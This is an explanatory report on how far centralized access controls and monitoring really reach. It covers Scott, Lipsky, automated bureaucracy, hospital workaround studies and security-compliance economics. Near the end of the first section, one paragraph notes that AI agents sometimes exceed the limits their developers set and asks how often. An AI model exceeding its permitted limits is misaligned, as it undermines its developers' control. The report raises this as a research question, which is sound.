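# Informal workarounds and the real reach of centralized digital control

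## What a control system claims and what it reaches

Organisations and governments use digital systems to decide who may open a door, a file or a website, and to keep track of what people do. How much such a system actually controls can differ from what its designers intended. *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, by Koppel, Smith and colleagues, describes locked emergency supply rooms with the code written on the door. The code was there so that a clinician who had forgotten it could still get emergency supplies.

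Officially, only people who know the code can enter that room, but in practice anyone who can read the posted code can get in. An administrator with a list of locked rooms would count it as secure, while a nurse on the night shift would count it as open. People who rely on a control system and people who oppose it can both overestimate its reach. A hospital may think its supplies are safer than they are, and a critic of state surveillance may think a government sees more than it does.

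### Terms

An **access control** is a mechanism that determines who may use a system, record, place or service. The PIN on a bank card is one. **Monitoring** means recording what people or programs do so that someone can act on it, as a shop does with a camera over the till. Someone has to use the recordings, because a camera does little to control people once they realise that nobody looks at the footage.

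A **workaround** is an informal way of getting something done that a rule or system blocks or makes harder. The writing on the supply-room door is a workaround, and so is a colleague's borrowed password. The term applies whatever the motive, so a thief and a hurried nurse may use the same workaround. **Friction** is the time, money, effort or attention that a control adds to an act without making it impossible. A website that requires a new code by text message at every visit adds friction. Most people still get in, but some give up.

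A **go-between** is an official, supervisor, broker or firm between the rule-maker and the person the rule applies to. A ticket inspector who lets a passenger off with a warning is a go-between, and the inspector's decision is in effect the railway's fare policy for that passenger. A **sanctioned exception** is an official way to override a control, usually one that leaves a record for later review. Many emergency exits work this way. Anybody can push the bar, but an alarm sounds and someone comes to ask why. If the supply room had a button that opened the door and logged the time, clinicians would have a sanctioned exception and much less need for the writing.

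### Reach

**Reach** is the share of the acts a rule-maker wants to stop that the control prevents, or that someone catches and acts on. The formula for it is this report's own device, a piece of bookkeeping that keeps different kinds of evidence comparable. Let N be the number of forbidden acts people would commit if there were no rule. Let W be the number they still commit by workaround, and c the share of W that someone catches and acts on. Then:

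Reach = 1 − W(1 − c)/N

Suppose people would commit 1,000 acts a year without a rule against them and 300 with it, and enforcers catch and act on a tenth of those 300. The rule prevents 700 acts and enforcers deal with 30, which leaves 270 that succeed without consequence. Reach is 1 − 270/1,000, or 73%.

There are two ways to raise that figure, and they can have nearly equal effects. If enforcers caught half of the 300 acts instead of a tenth, reach would rise to 85%. If the rule-maker halved the workarounds to 150 and enforcers still caught only a tenth, it would rise to 86.5%. Catching more workarounds needs more people watching and punishing, while reducing them might need only a better-designed door.

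N is the difficult term because nobody observes what would have happened without the rule. An assessor has to estimate it from a period before the rule, a place without it, or what people say they would have done. With the same 300 workarounds and the same tenth caught, reducing N from 1,000 to 500 lowers reach from 73% to 46%. A vendor can therefore make a product look better by assuming a lot of wrongdoing that would never have happened.

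High reach may be good or bad. The formula has no term for whether the rule is just, so a system that keeps strangers out of medical records and one that keeps citizens away from foreign news could both score 95%. It also has no term for legitimate work that the control blocks, since N counts only forbidden acts. If someone wipes the code off the supply-room door, the lock's reach probably goes up, but on some nights it will also keep out a doctor who is entitled to enter. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, an official bulletin on medical safety, describes workarounds as either "trash" or "treasure" depending on the circumstances, and suggests that hospitals report the ones that avert harm as well as the ones that cause it. An assessor therefore needs a separate account of how the control burdens people it was not meant to stop.

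### Scott on what the centre cannot see

Designers tend to judge a system by its own records, which leave things out. The political scientist James C. Scott gave the best-known explanation for this in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that states have to simplify a society before they can govern it, and that they lose local knowledge in doing so. He called the aim of this simplification *legibility*, which means arranging people, land and goods so that an official who has never been to a place can identify, count and tax what is there.

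Scott's lead essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, an online symposium on the book, describes a small road between the towns of Durham and Guilford in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so residents of each town know from the name where it leads. Several neighbouring towns also have a Durham Road. The local names suit everybody except outsiders, such as an ambulance dispatcher with a caller bleeding on "the Durham Road", so the state calls it Route 77.

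Surnames show the same process at the scale of a population, and Scott uses them to gauge how far a state extends. When Florence tried to register its inhabitants and their wealth in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. The register failed, largely because Tuscans understood its purpose and deliberately delayed complying.

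Scott compares the resulting records to abridged maps because they show only the parts of life that interest officials. Problems arise when people change their behavior in response to what is recorded. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, a reasonable proxy for size that an assessor could count from the street. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible. The treasury made up the lost revenue by raising the rate per opening, and the damage to the rural population's health lasted more than a century. An assessor could have confirmed that every window was counted and every bill paid, and still have missed most of what had happened.

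The part of Scott's argument most useful for judging a control system concerns work-to-rule strikes, in which workers follow every regulation and production nearly stops. This happens because any workplace relies on unwritten habits and improvisations that the rules often forbid. Scott concludes that a formal scheme depends on informal practices that it cannot create or maintain by itself. If he is right, the system depends on some of the acts in W, and a control that eliminated them would damage the organisation that installed it.

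In Scott's book, simplification led to great disasters, such as Soviet collectivisation and forced resettlement in Tanzania, only when combined with three other conditions: an uncritical faith in rational design, an authoritarian state ready to impose it, and a society too weak to resist. A company's badge readers also rely on simplification, but usually none of the other three conditions is present.

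The economist Brad DeLong raised a serious objection in the same symposium: a state that cannot see into society cannot protect anyone there. His example is the Roman emperor Justinian, who complained in 542 that great landlords were hiring away his frontier soldiers and keeping them on their estates as thugs. One such landlord, Flavius Apion, had once headed the emperor's administration. In a surviving letter, a tenant named Anoup, legally a free man, calls himself Apion's slave and begs for mercy over a debt. Justinian's inability to see into the countryside does not seem to have made Anoup any freer.

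Scott grants that the standardised French citizen, with equal rights in place of the old estates, was a great emancipation, but adds that the same standardisation made Napoleon's mass conscription possible. On bandits, Scott answers that the early Malay states were themselves pirate bands that had won control of a river or strait and learned to tax the trade instead of plundering it. That is a fair point about where states come from, but it does not help Anoup. DeLong's objection defeats the romantic reading of Scott, on which whatever escapes the state is free, but Scott's own introduction had already rejected that reading, and the objection does not refute the claim about informal practice. It does give a reason to ask, whenever a central system turns out to have low reach, who holds power in the space it fails to cover.

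Seeing is only part of control. *Becoming Legible to the State* (Okunogbe, 2025), a study of taxation, concludes that legibility and enforcement are both essential. In the formula, a government that can identify every tax evader but pursues none of them has a c of zero. Enforcement requires someone to act, and that person can often choose whether to do so.

### Lipsky on the people who apply the rule

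*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) gives the standard account of that choice. Street-level bureaucrats are public employees, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what happens to them. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Legislatures and senior officials still set the main rules, such as the level of a benefit and who qualifies for it. But police officers decide whose behaviour to overlook, and prison guards file damaging reports on inmates for "silent insolence", an offence that depends on whether a guard thinks an inmate gave a dirty look.

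On this account, the cause lies more in the job than in the character of the people doing it. Caseloads are too large and resources too small for anyone to treat each case as the rules imagine, so workers invent shortcuts that become routine. Go-betweens therefore affect two of the three quantities in reach. They can let a workaround pass, which raises W, and they can decline to act on one they have seen, which lowers c.

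*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) suggests that this bending of rules has a pattern. It models an official who follows a default rule but can override it only a limited number of times. The official does best to override only when the gain in the present case exceeds the expected gain from saving the override for later. With one override and two cases left, that threshold is the expected gain from overriding in the last case, where the gain counts as zero if the rule already gives the best answer. The official should save overrides when a few cases bring enormous gains, and use them early and routinely when the gains are all similar.

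The researchers compared this with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in either emergency shelter or scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when people moving out had recently freed places in it. Overrides also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain that. For all of these results, the researchers reconstructed the default rule from the records with a statistical method, so an "override" is a departure from the usual pattern and not necessarily from a written instruction. The finding about free places still fits Lipsky well, since how strictly officials apply a rule depends partly on what they have to offer that week.

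The serious objection to Lipsky is that computers have removed many of these people. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how this happened in two Dutch agencies. Officials in the student grants department once knew their applicants and judged them one by one. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car decided the student could pay for university without help. Computers arrived in the 1960s to store data and print letters. Each automated step required the step before it to be standard, and by the early 1980s officials only accepted or rejected the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided alone, and a person reviewed the case only if the student objected.

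Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could stop a driver and settle for a reprimand, and a prosecutor could later reduce the fine or drop the case. Under the new system a camera photographs the number plate and a central agency sends out a fixed fine with no human involvement. The new law also removed the chance of a lower fine for drivers who could prove that a road sign had been missing. Reach presumably rose, since fewer people could let a driver off, but measuring reach alone leaves out the harm to drivers who lost that chance.

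Bovens and Zouridis conclude that discretion moved to the system designers rather than vanishing. The designers had to turn vague legal terms into exact instructions, and they could get the law wrong for everybody at once. A Dutch court, for example, rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules built into the student grants system. Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to agencies that process thousands of similar cases under if-then rules, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

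Later evidence is mixed. de Boer and Raaphorst (2023) studied 549 Dutch inspectors and found that automation made them feel they had less discretion. Yet that feeling did not explain how they enforced the rules, and automation went with both a more legalistic style and more accommodation of the people they inspected. Northcott (2025), in *Automating street-level discretion*, reviewed the research and found that digital systems standardise front-line work and expose it to closer monitoring from above, but that workers find ways to resist. Lipsky's argument therefore still holds where a person has to interpret a situation, but it is much weaker where a machine can both detect the act and issue the penalty. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* adds that Lipsky paid too little attention to managers, who have discretion of their own. An assessor who finds no front-line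 clerk in the process should therefore check whether a manager is acting as the go-between.

### The questions to ask

Someone judging how far a control system reaches can take the questions in this order:

1. How often do people get round it, and how often would they have done the forbidden thing with no rule at all?
2. Why do they do it? A nurse who cannot work otherwise calls for a different response from a thief.
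3. Who lets it happen, and what do those people gain or avoid by letting it?
4. Does the control still achieve its purpose with the gaps it has?
5. What would it cost to close the gaps, and who would bear that cost?

Artificial intelligence raises the same issues in two settings. The first is the state, where the questions are how much more a government can see with AI and whether AI can replace the officials who used to decide whether to act. The second is AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. These agents sometimes exceed the limits their developers set. The questions here are how often that happens and how much of what researchers have learned from nurses, inspectors and taxpayers applies to software.

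## Measuring how often people get round a control

Estimating reach requires W, the number of forbidden acts that people still carry out through workarounds. People who break a rule at work have reasons to keep quiet about it, and some have done it for so long that they no longer think of it as breaking a rule. Researchers have tried watching them, interviewing them, sending them anonymous surveys, reading system logs, making unannounced checks, and asking questions in a form that hides any one person's answer. Hospitals are a good place to compare these methods because several teams have studied similar workarounds there and reported very different numbers.

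### Watching people work

For their 2015 study of computer access, Koppel and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, shadowed clinicians, and spoke to 19 security experts, IT staff and executives. They found whole units sharing one password, taped to the device it opened. At one hospital, clinicians had put styrofoam cups over the sensors that log users out when they walk away. At another, medical teams expected their most junior member to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard so that no session timed out.

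Some of the workarounds produced false or parallel records. Nurses had to log the exact minute a patient entered the operating theatre, but the theatre was two minutes' walk away and they could not enter a future time. They stayed logged in with the monitor off and came back afterwards to fill it in. Doctors kept "shadow notes", and nurses kept a single page, the "nurse's brain", with the day's tasks for all their patients. At a large city hospital, death certificates required a doctor's digital thumbprint, but the reader could read only one doctor's thumbs, so that doctor signed every certificate and appeared in the hospital's records to have an unusually high number of patient deaths.

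Koppel and colleagues call workarounds the norm rather than the exception, but they did not count how many clinicians shared a password or how many sessions ran under the wrong name. They also collected reports from medical discussion lists, where people are more likely to post a striking case than a dull one. The study is good evidence that these workarounds exist and of how they work, but an administrator could not tell from it whether a tenth or nine tenths of the staff use them.

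To measure a workaround rate by observation, researchers have to define a workaround in advance and record compliant acts too. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) did this for barcode systems in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*. A nurse using such a system scans the patient's wristband and the medicine's packaging, and the computer gives a warning if they do not match the prescription. Three trained pharmacy students accompanied nurses on medication rounds in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The nurses knew that someone was watching but not exactly what the observer was recording, a technique called disguised observation. The 272 nurses gave medicines 5,793 times, and 3,633 of these administrations (62.7%) involved at least one workaround. The most common kind, with 1,307 cases, was a departure from the basic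 procedure, such as not scanning at all.

van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, give 66% in their abstract for the same 5,793 administrations. The later paper prints the numerator, which does come to 62.7%, so that is the safer figure to use.

People tend to follow rules more closely when they are being watched, so observation usually undercounts workarounds. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, expected this of the nurses they observed. But the definition of a workaround can raise the count. The Dutch count includes 1,017 workarounds in scanning the patient, and a typical one was giving medicine to somebody who had no barcode wristband. Such cases belong in a measure of how often the system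 actually checks the patient's identity, but not in a measure of how often nurses choose to evade it.

The odds of a workaround also varied with the time of day. After adjustment for other factors, they were 3.6 times as high between 6 and 10 in the evening as in the early morning round, so an observer who came only in the mornings would have reported a lower figure. The Dutch result is not isolated. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a Norwegian study in which observers watched 44 nurses give 884 medications and found departures from policy in more than half of the observations.

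Observers can also miss a workaround when everyone on the ward treats it as the correct procedure. Koppel and colleagues warn in their 2008 study that some habits may have become "best practices" and so escaped the count. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, guarded against this in two Australian hospitals by mapping every step that policy prescribed for giving a medicine, then comparing that map with what nurses did over 91 full or partial shifts.

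### Asking people

Debono and colleagues also interviewed the nurses, and some denied using or tolerating workarounds that the observers saw routinely. Others talked about them, but in lowered voices and with words like "naughty" and "dodgy". Interviews therefore tend to underestimate how often people use workarounds, even when they are the best way to learn how people do it. Usually nobody has checked the numbers that interviewees give, such as one doctor's estimate in the 2015 study that logging in took nearly an hour and a half a day.

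Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, show how much the answer can depend on whom one asks. They studied an internal medicine department in a Dutch hospital that had introduced its electronic record system more than two years earlier, to find out which workarounds last once staff have had time to get used to a system. They found eleven, and sorted them into three types:

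- **Changing the order of steps.** Staff clicked away pop-up warnings unread. Doctors opened a patient's visit before the patient arrived, so that they could order blood tests in advance.
- **Entering data in unintended ways.** Staff copied and pasted old text, wrote in separate notes, left fields empty, entered false data, or shared logins.
- **Leaving the system.** Staff used paper, kept private Word or Excel files, gave spoken permission for a medicine, or took the scanner into a patient's room without the computer it belonged to.

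Sharing logins clearly broke hospital policy, and most interviewees denied doing it. Five members of the support team said it happened. The observers never saw it, but they watched for less than seven hours over six sessions and saw only four of the eleven workarounds themselves. The support staff's reports could overstate how common sharing was, because all five may have been thinking of the same doctor.

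The researchers were surprised that nurses seemed to use fewer kinds of workaround than doctors, and suggested this was because the nurses were younger. A simpler explanation may be that the scheduled observations followed four doctors and two support workers, but no nurses.

An anonymous survey removes some of the fear and reaches more people. Hassidim, Korach and colleagues surveyed Hebrew-speaking medical staff in 2014 for *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*. They asked respondents whether anyone had ever shared a login with them, because this is easier to admit than sharing one's own. Of the 299 people who answered, 220 (73.6%) said yes, including all 45 residents (doctors training in a specialty) but only 38 of the 66 nurses (58%). Students and interns also received more logins than the average respondent, while senior doctors did not clearly differ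 from the rest.

The researchers recruited respondents by emailing colleagues and posting the survey in Facebook groups for medical staff. They estimate that about 2,500 people saw it, so only about 12% answered. If none of the others had ever received a colleague's login, the true share among the 2,500 would be 9%, and if all of them had, it would be 97%. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey cannot rule out a figure of 50%. The direction of the error is also unclear, because people interested in privacy may have been more likely to respond, and they could be either more careful with passwords or more exasperated by them. The residents' result is harder to dismiss, because all 45 reported the practice, so it was probably common however they came to take the survey.

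The question also covered respondents' whole careers, so a senior doctor may have been remembering a month as an intern. The 73.6% figure counts people who received logins, not those who gave them out. One doctor can give a login to a whole ward of students, so the share of staff who hand out their passwords may be well below 73.6%.

Figures like this tend to change when they are reported elsewhere. In a press release about the survey, Ben-Gurion University (2017) wrote that respondents had "used" another person's password, although the question was whether anyone had shared one with them. The release also mentions 77% of students and 83% of interns. These are the shares who cited not having their own account as a reason, but a quick reader could mistake them for the shares who had borrowed a login.

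### The list experiment

Anonymity helps only if respondents believe they have it. In a **list experiment**, even the researcher never learns what any one person has done. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless statements, such as "I worked a night shift last month", "I cycle to work", "I have worked at more than two hospitals" and "I ate lunch at my desk yesterday". The other group sees the same four plus "I used a colleague's password last month". Everyone reports how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones.

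Because the lists were assigned at random, the harmless statements should apply equally often in both groups, and any difference between the average counts should come from the fifth statement. If the average is 1.8 without that statement and 2.1 with it, the difference is 0.3, so an estimated 30% of respondents used a colleague's password last month. An individual nurse's answer of "three" doesn't show whether that nurse did so.

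The drawback is that the estimate is noisy. People differ in how many harmless statements apply to them, and that variation, which has nothing to do with passwords, ends up in the result. Take 1,000 respondents, 500 in each group, whose counts have a standard deviation of about 1. The standard error of the difference is then:

√(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.063

This gives a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 42%. If the same 1,000 people had honestly answered a direct question and 30% had said yes, the interval would run from about 27% to 33%. The list experiment would need roughly 19 times as many respondents to be that precise. With 299 people, the number surveyed by Hassidim and colleagues, the interval around a 30% result would run from about 7% to 53%. The method is worth using when a direct question would get many false answers and the sample is large.

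The list experiment has its own biases. Someone to whom all five statements apply can only answer truthfully by revealing that they have used a colleague's password, and may say "four" instead, which makes the estimate too low. Researchers try to prevent this by choosing harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person. Careless answers can make the estimate too high when the behaviour is rare. People who pick a number at random average 2 on the four-item list and 2.5 on the five-item list, which adds 0.5 to the difference between the lists, as if half of them had used a colleague's password. If 10% of respondents answer that way, and 2% of the rest have used a colleague's password, the estimate is nearly 7%.

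None of these hospital studies used a list experiment. The method would suit login sharing, which most staff know is forbidden, but it would be less useful for measuring a habit that nurses no longer regard as a workaround, because they would leave it out of their count without meaning to hide it.

### Reading the logs

System logs cover every user at all hours and don't rely on people admitting to workarounds, but they contain only what people enter or scan. The 2008 study by Koppel and colleagues is useful here because it combined logs with four other methods, including direct observation and interviews, across five hospitals. The log data covered 307,698 administrations of medicines at four of the hospitals in a single month. Nurses overrode the system in 10.3% of these to record the medicine as given without a confirming scan of its barcode, and in 4.2% without a confirming scan of the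 patient's wristband.

The researchers warn against reading these figures as workaround rates. Some overrides had a good reason, such as a torn barcode or a patient in isolation, so counting them as evasion would make the figure too high. Other workarounds leave a record that looks compliant, such as scanning the copies of patients' barcodes that nurses had fixed to doorframes, carts and their own belt rings. The study identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Observation helped to identify 13 of the 15 types, and the logs only three. The stated reasons for 24,620 of the 31,772 medication overrides show that something would not scan, but not why.

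Nobody can attribute the gap between the 10.3% from American logs and the 62.7% from Dutch observers to the method alone, because the hospitals, years and definitions also differ. The two figures therefore can't show what share of workarounds the logs miss.

Logs are much better at showing variation between wards and over time, which a single average would hide. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* analyses 613,868 administrations on five wards of a London hospital trust between April 2019 and July 2020. Nurses scanned 67% of medicines on one urology ward and 5.6% on the acute medical ward. On the acute ward, scanning fell from around 25% when the system arrived to about 5%. On a neurology ward where a senior nurse ran a campaign to encourage scanning, it rose from under 20% to over 55%.

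Nurses there who did not scan had to choose a reason from a menu. Over time the most frequent choice became "barcode unreadable", the first option listed, so some nurses probably picked it because it came first.

Staff can also record things that did not happen. A nurse told Boonstra and colleagues that when she empties a catheter bag at 11 p.m. she enters the time as 9.59, because the system closes the day at ten. In the Australian study by Debono and colleagues, nurses marked late medicines as "delayed" to clear the overdue alert. *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records* includes a nurse's account of sometimes working all day under the login of someone from the previous shift, which put all the day's records and charges under that colleague's name. An auditor searching that log for password sharing would find no record of the second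 nurse, only a colleague who seemed to have worked a double shift.

To find out how misleading a log is, researchers can observe the same acts it records. In *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) plan to do this for 3,600 doses on nine wards in three hospital trusts. They intend to match each alert in the log with what an observer saw, to work out which alerts reflected a real error. They scheduled the final phase for January to March 2026. They list as a limitation that people may behave differently when observed.

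Otherwise, publications from 2025 and 2026 have added little, because their evidence is often years old. The London logs end in 2020, and the Australian fieldwork seems to date from around 2010, judging by the study's ethics approvals. *Safeguarding patient privacy in eHealth systems* reports a November 2024 survey of 122 hospital staff in Switzerland and Germany, but its sample questions are about how responsible people feel for patient data and which safeguards they know of, not whether they have ever borrowed a login. The most recent rate for login sharing still appears to be the one Hassidim and colleagues collected in 2014.

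### Checking without warning

An unannounced check catches people before they can tidy up. An auditor might walk through a ward at a random hour and count the unattended computers that are still logged in. This avoids false answers and records, but it is more likely to catch long lapses than short ones. Suppose that in one day staff leave one computer logged in for an hour and ten others for two minutes each. The first computer accounts for 60 of the 80 minutes. A random visit gives a fair idea of how long patient data lie exposed, but will miss most of the eleven lapses.

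Walk-throughs usually underestimate how many times people get round a control, especially after the first ward has warned the others. They overestimate it if the auditor visits only wards that already have a bad reputation.

In another kind of check, a tester phones staff, pretends to be from the IT department and asks for their password. This measures how many would give it away if asked, which could be far more than the number who do so in a normal month. The result is useful for judging how exposed a hospital is to a thief, but it is a poor estimate of W.

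People use some workarounds so openly that researchers can simply watch them do it. Koppel and colleagues cite a researcher who saw clinicians offer their logged-in session to the next user as a "professional courtesy", sometimes during security training.

### Reading an evasion figure

Before using any evasion figure, an assessor should find out whom the researchers counted, over what period, and whether they counted people or acts. Counting people instead of acts can change the figure greatly. Suppose every nurse on a ward randomly skips the scan for 2% of doses. After 100 doses, a given nurse has an 87% chance of having skipped at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The ward's log would show a 2% evasion rate, but a survey asking nurses whether they had ever skipped a scan would soon find that nearly all of them had. Some popular figures, such as downloads of VPNs (programs that can get round website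 blocks), count neither people nor acts of evasion.

The main hospital figures compare as follows:

| Source | Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassidim and colleagues | 73.6% | People who had received a colleague's login, among 299 volunteers | Whole career |
| Koppel and colleagues, 2008 | 10.3% | Medicines recorded without a confirming scan | One month |
| van der Veen and colleagues | 62.7% | Medicines given with at least one workaround | Observed rounds, 2014 to 2016 |
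| *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* | 33% to 94%, by ward | Medicines not scanned | 16 months |

The formula for reach only works with counts of acts. If the Dutch nurses would have scanned nothing without the barcode rule, N is all 5,793 administrations and W is the 3,633 that involved a workaround. If no manager acted on those workarounds afterwards, c is zero, and reach is 1 − 3,633/5,793, or 37%. The 73.6% can't be used in the formula because it counts a doctor who borrowed a login once, ten years ago, the same as one who does it every morning.

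## Finding out why they do it

A Dutch hospital with thousands of barcode workarounds could not decide from the count alone whether to discipline its nurses or buy better scanners. Researchers who have asked staff why they break rules usually conclude that people weigh the effort of following a rule against the work they are there to do, and tend to put the work first. Security managers often assume instead that these staff have not understood the rule, and send them on a training course.

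### The compliance budget

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on how complying would burden or benefit them personally, and on what they thought the organisation stood to gain or lose. The researchers concluded that each employee has a **compliance budget**, a limited amount of effort to spend on security.

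Moore, Ickes and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling and Analysis of Insider Compliance with Security Policy*, set out the idea in four steps:

1. An employee will put only so much effort into security, counting effort as the employee perceives it.
2. The employee is therefore less likely to follow a rule that seems to cost much more than it brings.
3. The effort adds up over time. Once employees reach their limit, they become less likely to follow any rule that takes effort.
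4. The faster they approach the limit, the less likely they are to comply.

The third step means that one rule can fail because of another. Suppose a company starts making staff change their passwords every month, and in response they stop encrypting their memory sticks. The encryption rule has not changed, so an assessor who studies only encryption will not find the cause.

In the slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse counts mental effort, delay and the trouble of restarting interrupted work among the costs, and states that perceived cost matters more than measurable cost. Some measurable costs were still large, such as 30 minutes a day spent logging in, or four new passwords a year for a system the employee opened once or twice.

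Seventeen interviews can suggest an explanation but can't show how much of the behaviour it accounts for. Moore and colleagues reproduce the results of a 2019 meta-analysis of 95 studies on compliance with security policies. The correlation between the burden of complying and compliance was −0.57, where −1 would mean that compliance fell in perfect step as the burden rose. Compliance correlated at 0.58 with personal norms, 0.42 with the certainty of detection, 0.32 with the severity of punishment and only 0.09 with rewards.

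That supports the compliance budget, but the correlation for effort varied widely by region. It was −0.90 in Europe, −0.27 in North America and −0.13 in the Asia-Pacific region, and the European figure came from only six studies with 976 people in total. An assessor in Singapore therefore has little reason to assume that effort explains most of what staff do. Causation could also run partly the other way, since people who dislike a rule may describe it as more of a burden.

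### What a minute costs

One doctor's complaint in the 2015 hospital study by Koppel and colleagues shows how short delays add up. A clinic's dictation system logged the doctor out after five minutes, and logging back in took one minute. The doctor estimated that this used up almost 1.5 hours of a 14-hour day.

If each login takes a minute, 1.5 hours is 90 logins, or about one every nine minutes, and 11% of a 14-hour day. The estimate is at least possible, because a system that logged the doctor out after five idle minutes could force a login every six minutes, or 140 in 14 hours. Ninety is still a lot, and nobody timed the logins. But if people act on how much time they think they lose, the estimate helps to explain why a doctor would look for a way round the timeout, even if the true figure was 45 minutes.

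Faster logins could remedy this. If each login took ten seconds, 90 of them would take 15 minutes, and an unattended computer would still lock after five minutes. A longer timeout would also save the doctor time, but it would leave patients' records open on an empty desk for longer.

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research (2009) argued that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible economic decision. He applied this reasoning to everyone online in the United States. One example is the advice to read web addresses carefully to avoid phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into typing their passwords.

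Herley put annual American phishing losses at $60 million. That is 33 cents for each of 180 million online adults, or just under three minutes of work at the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each year costs more than it saves, even if it prevents all phishing. If these adults each spent a minute a day reading web addresses, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, about 265 times the losses.

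If a fraction *p* of users falls victim to an attack each year and each victim loses *H* hours, a precaution against it should take each user no more than *pH* hours a year. In Herley's example, 1% of users fall victim each year and each loses ten hours, so the limit is 0.1 hours a year, or about one second a day.

Users had even less reason to make the effort because banks covered most of the losses. American rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if they reported the theft within two days. Herley also found no evidence that browser warnings about faulty website security certificates had ever saved a user from harm. Legitimate sites with expired or badly configured certificates caused almost all of these warnings.

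Herley accepts that much of the advice does some good, but objects to the effort it takes to follow. But the $60 million in his calculation is what criminals stole from people who were already taking some precautions, and losses might be much higher if everybody stopped. The calculation is therefore a good argument against adding more advice, but a weaker one for abandoning the precautions people already take.

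A more common reply is that people who take shortcuts do not bear the harm they do to others. This barely weakens the phishing figures, because the $60 million covers direct losses to both customers and banks. The reply matters much more in the workplace. In *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*, Liu, Wang and Camp describe "inadvertent insiders", trusted employees who mean no harm but whose carelessness lets an outsider use their privileges. They propose giving each employee a risk budget, with incentives to stay within the level of risk the organisation accepts.

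Koppel and colleagues cite cases in which hospital doctors ordered medicines for the wrong patient because a computer was still open at another patient's record. Leaving the record open saved someone a few seconds but put a patient at risk.

Suppose a safeguard takes each of a firm's 1,000 employees one minute a day. Over 220 working days that is about 3,667 hours, worth $110,000 at $30 an hour. If the safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a $5 million breach by three percentage points, it saves an expected $150,000, more than the lost time is worth. Yet each employee loses nearly four hours a year and may gain nothing, so skipping it can be rational for the employee and bad for the firm. If the safeguard lowers the chance by only one point, it saves an expected $50,000, and employees who ignore it leave the firm better off. The disagreement is therefore often about how much a safeguard reduces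 harm, and Herley complained that security specialists seldom had the data to know.

### Shadow security

Some employees who cannot follow a safeguard build their own. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse named this practice **shadow security** in *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014). One employee who had no encrypted memory stick moved files on an ordinary one and deleted the copy afterwards, knowing that this "isn't perfect".

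The study draws on 118 interviews, each about 50 minutes long, with staff of one multinational company in the United States and Britain. The company invited all employees to take part through its newsletter, and its head of information security promised that nobody would identify them or follow up on what they said. The researchers booked the first 120 people to reply and paid participants the equivalent of $40. They asked about security policies without encouraging anyone to confess to breaking them, then sorted the answers into recurring themes.

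All 118 understood that they handled sensitive information, and 108 said they took steps to protect it. But 53 said that a security mechanism had blocked their main task, and 43 had turned to unofficial methods in response. Thirty-seven wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used, and took some care to protect the paper.

Thirteen people described workers using a colleague's account because official access took so long to arrive. One new team member waited about four months for access and left shortly after getting it. Another employee carried two laptops because neither could be used for the whole job. A third had learned to ask outside contacts to change a file's extension to get it past the company's filter.

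This is strong evidence that conscientious people break security rules, but poor evidence of what share of rule-breakers are conscientious. People who answer a newsletter item about security probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and someone selling customer data would be unlikely to volunteer for an interview.

Homemade safeguards can also be weaker than their users think. For instance, deleting a file from an ordinary memory stick often leaves data that someone else can recover, though it is still better than leaving the file there. The formula for reach counts both cases as the same failure of the encryption rule, so where shadow security is common, a low reach can make information look less protected than it is.

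### Four causes and how to tell them apart

According to Kirlappos and colleagues, employees break security rules because they don't know about the rule or the risk, find compliance too burdensome, or find it impossible. An assessor should rule out ignorance first, because telling people about a rule is easy. If people know the rule, the assessor should then find out whether they break it because it stops them doing their job, because it is too burdensome to follow, because they reject it, or because they gain privately from breaking it. People are likely to respond differently to a tighter control depending on which of these causes applies.

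If a rule blocks the job, tightening it either stops the work or drives people to a more dangerous workaround. Koppel and colleagues describe a record system that stopped doctors from ending a session for certain patients until they had ordered a blood thinner, even if the patient was already taking one. The doctors ordered a second dose, which could have killed the patient if anyone had given it, then logged out, logged back in and cancelled it. To find out whether a rule blocks the job, the assessor can ask an experienced employee to work one shift strictly by the rules, with someone standing by to prevent harm. If the employee cannot finish the job, training or punishing staff will not solve the problem.

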